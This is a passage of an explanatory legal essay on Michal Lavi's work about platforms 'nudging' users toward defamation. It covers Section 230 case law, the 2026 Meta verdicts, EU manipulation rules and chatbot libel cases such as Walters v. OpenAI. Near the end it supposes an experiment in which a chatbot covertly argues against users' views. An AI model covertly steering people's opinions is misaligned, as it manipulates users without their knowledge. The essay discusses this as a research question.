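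The point about design works well for inducement, since TheDirty.com could rename its button without examining any stories. It works less well for weak nudges, where liability depends on leaving a particular post up. Suppose a roofer tells a complaint site that a customer's story is false. The site can't easily find out who is right, and it gains little by keeping one review. If it deletes the review and the customer was telling the truth, other homeowners lose a useful warning. Lavi's requirement of actual knowledge helps only if an accusation alone does not count as knowledge that a post is defamatory.

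Spier and Van Loo point out that legal scholars have mostly relied on intuition about such costs, and that formal economic models have yet to emphasise the effect on innovation. They cite one study of medical devices in which liability did more to increase demand for new technology than to discourage it. This challenges the assumption that liability always stifles innovation, but it is weak evidence about how liability would affect honest negative reviews. Neither side has strong evidence on how many lawful complaints Lavi's rules would remove.

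### Is knowledge enough?

In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the oldest major decision on Section 230, the Fourth Circuit rejected almost exactly the kind of claim that Lavi's lighter standard would allow. The plaintiff complained that AOL had taken too long to remove defamatory messages posted by an unidentified user. The court held that deciding whether to withdraw a post is a publisher's traditional function and that AOL was immune. Lavi would avoid this result by treating the nudge as a contribution to the content, but courts have generally refused to do that, even for sites like Ripoff Report.

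The Supreme Court has also been reluctant to base liability on knowledge in other areas of law. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism law, alleging that the companies knew the group used their services and that their algorithms recommended its material. The Court held that these allegations did not amount to aiding and abetting the attack. The ruling weakens Lavi's case for holding companies liable for personalised recommendations based on general knowledge. It has less bearing on her lighter standard, which requires knowledge of a particular post.

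*Cox*, the 2026 copyright case, is harder to distinguish on that ground because the company had received very specific warnings. Cox received at least 163,148 infringement notices over two years and cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. Cox still won because contributory infringement requires intent, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026).

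A duty to act on notice is less drastic for websites than for internet providers, because a website can delete one post, while a provider's remedy is to disconnect a customer and perhaps their whole household.

An older rule in defamation law suits Lavi's argument better than copyright law does. Before 1996, New York courts distinguished publishers from distributors, and held distributors liable only if they knew the material was defamatory. In *Anderson*, Judge Matey argued in a separate opinion that Section 230 protects a platform for hosting a user's video but not for knowingly distributing or recommending one that it knows could be harmful. The majority did not decide the point. If courts adopted his reading, victims could sue over libels that platforms knowingly distributed. But the rule would apply whether or not the platform had nudged anyone, so Lavi's category of weak nudges would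 no longer matter much.

In Europe, a host's liability already depends largely on what it knows. Under the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000, a passive host was not liable for illegal content unless it knew of the content and failed to remove it. Estonian courts nevertheless held the news site Delfi liable for defamatory comments that it had removed on request, and in 2015 the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of Delfi's freedom of expression. A year later, the court sided with a Hungarian site in a case about milder comments. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 kept the rule that hosts lose protection if they know of illegal content and do not act promptly. Lavi, writing when the older directive applied, thought a platform that nudged users towards particular kinds of speech would probably lose its protection even without such knowledge.

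### The 2026 rulings on platform design

Two American juries ruled against social media companies in March 2026. In one case, New Mexico had sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, over child safety on its platforms. The jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law, including by making false statements about safety and enabling child sexual exploitation, JURIST reported in *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* (2026). The jury counted 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, for a total of $375 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice.

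A judge then heard the state's claim that the platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's health or safety. In August he ordered Meta to pay $567 million towards repairing the harm to young people, as KANW reported in *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M for youth harm abatement* (2026). He also required changes over five years, including monthly limits on teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram and tighter controls on adults who contact minors. Meta said it would appeal, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*. The judge had rejected Meta's Section 230 defence, though Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* describes how he tried in his decision to avoid remedies that might conflict with the statute.

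A Los Angeles jury returned the other verdict, against Meta and Google, within 24 hours of the New Mexico one. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* attributes both verdicts to the plaintiffs' strategy of focusing on the companies' conduct instead of what users had posted.

Lavi also wants courts to look at a platform's conduct, so the verdicts are encouraging for her general approach. But a defamation victim would have trouble suing the same way. New Mexico could challenge both Meta's own statements about safety and the features that let adults contact children. Jones could object to the "submit dirt" button, but her injury came from what a user wrote after pressing it, and she would have to prove that the user's words were defamatory.

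## Later writing on manipulation by recommendation systems and chatbots

The young people in the New Mexico case were users of the platforms that harmed them. Lavi's 2018 article left harm to users for future research, along with the question of when a nudge is manipulation. She took up both in later articles and came to favour a liability standard she had once rejected.

### From third parties to users

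*Targeting Exceptions* (Lavi, 2021), which studies how platforms spread false news, still deals mainly with harm to other people. In one of its examples, a Trump campaign advertisement accused Joe Biden of promising Ukraine money to fire a prosecutor who had investigated a company with ties to his son. CNN refused to air the ad because it found no evidence for the claim, but Facebook turned down the Biden campaign's request to remove it. The victims here are Biden and, in Lavi's view, the public, because false stories erode democracy.

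The 2021 article sorts platforms' conduct by role: hosting posts, moderating them, recommending them and selling targeted advertisements. Lavi argues that liability should match the role. This is easier to apply than her 2018 scheme, because a court can more easily tell whether a platform recommended a post than judge how much choice a design left users. But the role alone is a weaker guide to blame, since the same system may recommend both a libel and a useful warning.

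In her next article, *Manipulating, Lying, and Engineering the Future*, Lavi (2023) argues that companies use personal data to steer consumers towards purchases that may harm them. She later summarised her view that manipulation is an intentional attempt to influence someone's behaviour by exploiting a bias or vulnerability. A nudge, by contrast, needs only a harmful effect to count as evil.

She would require powerful commercial speakers to disclose the context of their advertisements and avoid false information. If they lied or failed to make a required disclosure about a product, consumers could claim compensation for the infringement of their autonomy. She would also limit how long companies could keep personal data for commercial purposes. She does not want to ban manipulation, because a ban could undermine free markets and even free speech.

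The remedy is narrower than the problem she describes. If a company works out when a customer feels lonely and shows him an accurate, properly labelled advertisement at that moment, it has exploited a vulnerability but owes him nothing. Disclosure makes more sense here than in defamation, because the person who reads it is the one the company is trying to influence. But as Lavi pointed out in 2018, a nudge often still influences people after they learn about it.

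### Negligent design

Lavi thinks disclosure is inadequate for children, who may be too young to understand it. *Targeting Children* (Lavi, 2024) begins with Bella Herndon, a 15-year-old who killed herself after watching *13 Reasons Why*, a Netflix series about a girl's suicide. Her father sued Netflix for recommending the series to vulnerable children, not for making it. A federal court dismissed the suit, and the Ninth Circuit refused to revive it because he had filed too late. Lavi had submitted a brief supporting him.

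She cites a study that found a 28.9% increase in suicides among Americans aged 10 to 17 in the month after the series came out. This is a reason to worry about the series, but it is much weaker evidence about recommendations, because a comparison over time cannot separate their effect from the effects of the series and its publicity.

Under Lavi's proposal, a platform would breach a duty of care if it made personalised recommendations to anyone under 18. To keep recommending content to adults, a platform would have to verify users' ages, send no recommendations to people who declined the check, and have adults opt in. Children and their families could sue if a child received recommendations of harmful content, acted on them, and suffered severe injury or died.

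In 2018 Lavi rejected negligence as too open-ended and too vulnerable to hindsight bias. She doesn't return to that objection when she sets out the new duty. Her reasons for it are that companies should pay for the harm their recommendations do to society, that the duty would encourage safer design, and that courts had begun to accept claims about negligent design.

Although Lavi calls the wrong negligent design, a ban on targeting minors works more like a fixed rule. A court would only have to decide whether the platform had sent a minor recommendations, and hindsight would not distort that decision. But she also defends a looser alternative that would forbid only recommendations of harmful content. Courts would then have to weigh costs and benefits to decide how much programming, auditing and monitoring was reasonable, which is the sort of judgment she distrusted in 2018.

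Lavi's concern for children does not fully explain the change. She cites her 2020 article *Do Platforms Kill?*, which was about content that incites violence against third parties, as having already proposed a duty of care for algorithmic targeting.

Two lawsuits over Snapchat's Speed Filter, which let users record how fast they were travelling, strongly support Lavi's argument. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of two boys who had died in a high-speed crash alleged that the filter encouraged reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar the claim, because it concerned Snap's design of its own product. The trial court later found that the filter realistically had no purpose except to encourage users to travel fast and record themselves doing it.

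In *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), a driver trying to reach 100 miles an hour for a photo with Snapchat's Speed Filter hit another car, and someone in that car suffered permanent brain damage. Georgia's Supreme Court let the suit continue because Snapchat could reasonably have foreseen the risk.

*Maynard* resembles the situation in "Evil Nudges" more closely than it resembles harm to children. A design pushed a user towards dangerous conduct, the user injured a stranger, and the stranger's side sued the designer. But *Maynard* would not solve a defamation victim's problem, because gossip, unlike a car crash, harms people through words that a user wrote, and Section 230 still covers those.

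Causation was also simpler in the Snapchat cases. The trial court in *Lemmon* saw no causal gap between the filter's design and the crash. Lavi points out that a platform's data can show whether a child found a video through the recommendation algorithm or by searching. That cannot establish what the child would have done without the recommendation, and she acknowledges that not every child who received such material acted on it.

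Her argument about free speech has changed too. In 2018 she treated many nudges as the platform's own speech, which Section 230 would not protect. In 2024 she argued that recommendations come from algorithms and deserve weaker free speech protection than human expression, if any. If courts agreed with her, they could avoid the dilemma that the New York appeals court described in the Buffalo case, because a recommendation would be the company's own act but would not receive full First Amendment protection. The Supreme Court left room for that position in *Moody*.

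Lavi adds that her rule would not silence anyone, since users could still search for anything. Age checks are harder to defend. Goldman, who opposed a California law that pushed websites to estimate users' ages, argued that such checks obstruct adults as well as children. People who refused Lavi's check would lose only recommendations, but those who accepted would have to submit identification or have a third party vouch for them. She concedes that such sensitive data can leak.

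### Hidden influence and duties of loyalty

Other scholars started with the user, including Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), whose *Online Manipulation* defines manipulation as hidden influence that subverts a person's decision-making by exploiting weaknesses in how they think or feel. Persuasion, by contrast, appeals openly to a person's judgment, and coercion removes the acceptable alternatives. Under this definition, only some nudges are manipulative, and people can be manipulated without being led to believe anything false.

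One of their examples is Uber. Drivers earn more per trip when cars are scarce and prices surge, but the company does better when there are plenty of cars. A driver who tried to log off might see a message that he was $10 away from making $330. Even if the sum was correct, the message could exploit people's preoccupation with goals.

By this standard, TheDirty.com's "submit dirt" button is hardly manipulative, since anyone can see what it asks for. A review site's unbalanced menu is more plausibly manipulative, because users may not notice how it affects their choice. Lavi ranks the two in the opposite order, treating the button as a strong nudge and the menu as a weak one. Her ranking reflects the danger to the person being written about, while Susser and colleagues' definition concerns the writer's autonomy, the ability to make decisions he can recognise as his own. Their definition also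 differs from Sunstein's test, under which visible influence can be manipulative if it bypasses reflection.

It is less clear how often companies exploit users in this way. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported that a leaked Facebook document described how advertisers could reach teenagers as young as 14 when they felt insecure or worthless. Lavi writes as if Facebook had actually targeted them with advertisements at those moments. Susser and colleagues are more careful. They report Facebook's reply that the features were not meant for targeting advertisements, and note that the company did not deny that its insights could be used to influence vulnerable teenagers.

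The legal scholar Jack Balkin argues that companies that hold personal data should owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. He compares these companies to doctors and lawyers, whom clients must trust with information that could hurt them. The duty of loyalty would cover the lonely customer in the earlier example even if the advertisement were accurate, because it would bar the company from using his mood against him.

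Lavi considered this idea in 2018 and thought such duties would help but would not protect third parties. This limitation is serious for defamation, because a gossip site could fulfill its duty of loyalty to a user who enjoys gossip without helping the woman he writes about.

### Two European rules

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025.

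Article 5 applies to harm to the person manipulated or to "another person", so it could in principle cover the victims Lavi wrote about in 2018. An AI system that covertly steered users into libelling a business might fall under it if the harm were serious enough. A fixed slogan or a "submit dirt" button would not, because neither is an AI system. The Act relies on regulators and fines, so a victim who wanted compensation would need another legal basis.

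Article 25 of the Digital Services Act applies to the design of online platforms whether or not they use AI. It forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The rule has applied generally since February 2024, with exemptions for small companies and for practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act. One breach concerned the blue checkmark, which users could buy even though it looked like proof that X had verified their identity.

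Article 25 would cover the unbalanced review menu if the menu impaired users' choices enough. But it protects the platform's users. The roofer whom the reviews accuse may never have used the platform, and any benefit to him would be incidental.

### How strong is covert influence?

In "Evil Nudges," Lavi claims that big data, AI and internet-connected devices enable "unprecedented hyperinfluence." Others had made similar claims before her. Susser and colleagues cite Ryan Calo's 2014 work on "digital market manipulation" and Karen Yeung's 2017 work on "hypernudging."

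Researchers could test part of the claim by comparing hidden and open influence. One group could use a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on a policy whenever the topic came up, while another group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

If the covert arguments changed more opinions than the open conversation, that would support Lavi's worry. If the open conversation changed more, the stronger influence would usually count as persuasion rather than manipulation, when manipulation is defined as hidden influence.

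But such an experiment would be a poor test of nudges. The chatbot would try to change opinions by arguing, whereas a menu or default can change what people do without changing what they believe. Someone whose opinion of a roofer hasn't worsened may still pick "con artists" because the site offers no milder heading. Lavi's claim about hyperinfluence remains unproven for defamation, and the best evidence would come from a trial that changed a site's menus or prompts and counted the false accusations that followed.

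### When a chatbot writes the harmful sentence

If someone asks a chatbot about a roofer and it invents a fraud conviction, the company's own system has written the false statement, whereas on a gossip site a user writes the libel. Because no other person wrote the chatbot's statement, the roofer may not need a theory that holds the company responsible for someone else's words, and Section 230 is a weaker defence.

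The legal scholar Eugene Volokh argued early on that AI companies could be liable for defamatory output. In *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, Volokh reports that Goldberg, an expert on tort law, largely agrees. Goldberg thinks these companies are substantially more vulnerable to defamation claims than traditional internet platforms, although he finds the prospects for liability in some ways less grim than Volokh does.

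A user can still share the blame by asking for a lie or repeating one. A man who tells a chatbot to invent a scandal about his neighbour is pushing the system towards defamation, which is the reverse of an evil nudge.

In the best-known American ruling so far, *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely said the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. *Defamation in the AI Era*, a guide by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, explains that the journalist knew ChatGPT might fabricate things, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as a statement of fact. A year later, Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, still considered the case one of the most significant on the subject, but thought Walters had lost on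 fairly conventional grounds that left important questions open.

A warning that a chatbot invents things can protect the person the chatbot describes if readers take the warning seriously enough to disbelieve the answer, whereas a notice that the gossip site TheDirty.com encourages nasty stories does little for the subject of a story.

Disclaimers may not protect companies from liability for defamatory AI answers. *AI liability in defamation* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025) quotes Volokh's argument that even if users think AI is no more reliable than gossip, the law recognises that gossip can be damaging. The article adds that people may trust AI answers more when they appear inside a search engine. It also discusses a suit by Wolf River, a solar company that says it lost contracts because Google's AI made false statements about it. If Wolf River proves those losses, it will be hard to argue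 that nobody believed the statements. *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (Bloomberg Government) advises companies not to rely on disclaimers alone and recommends human review for sensitive subjects such as crime and health.

Fault is a further difficulty. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, caution that words such as "lie" should not suggest that an AI system acts consciously or with purpose. A court would have to look for fault in the company's conduct. Lavi's inducement standard would apply to a chatbot that a company had built to produce malicious gossip, but not to an ordinary one that sometimes gets facts wrong. Lidsky and Daves (2025), in *Inevitable Errors*, argue that defamation law must adapt to such mistakes as it did to the printing press and the telegraph.

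Lavi discusses AI libel only briefly in *Targeting Children*, where she draws on Volokh's proposal for "notice and blocking". Under this proposal, once a company had actual notice that its system was producing a particular falsehood, it would have to take steps to block the falsehood. The proposal resembles Lavi's 2018 rule for weak nudges.

Blocking is harder than deleting a post, though, because a chatbot can repeat the false claim of a conviction in different words the next time someone asks about the roofer. If the company stops it from discussing him at all, customers also lose accurate information about his work.
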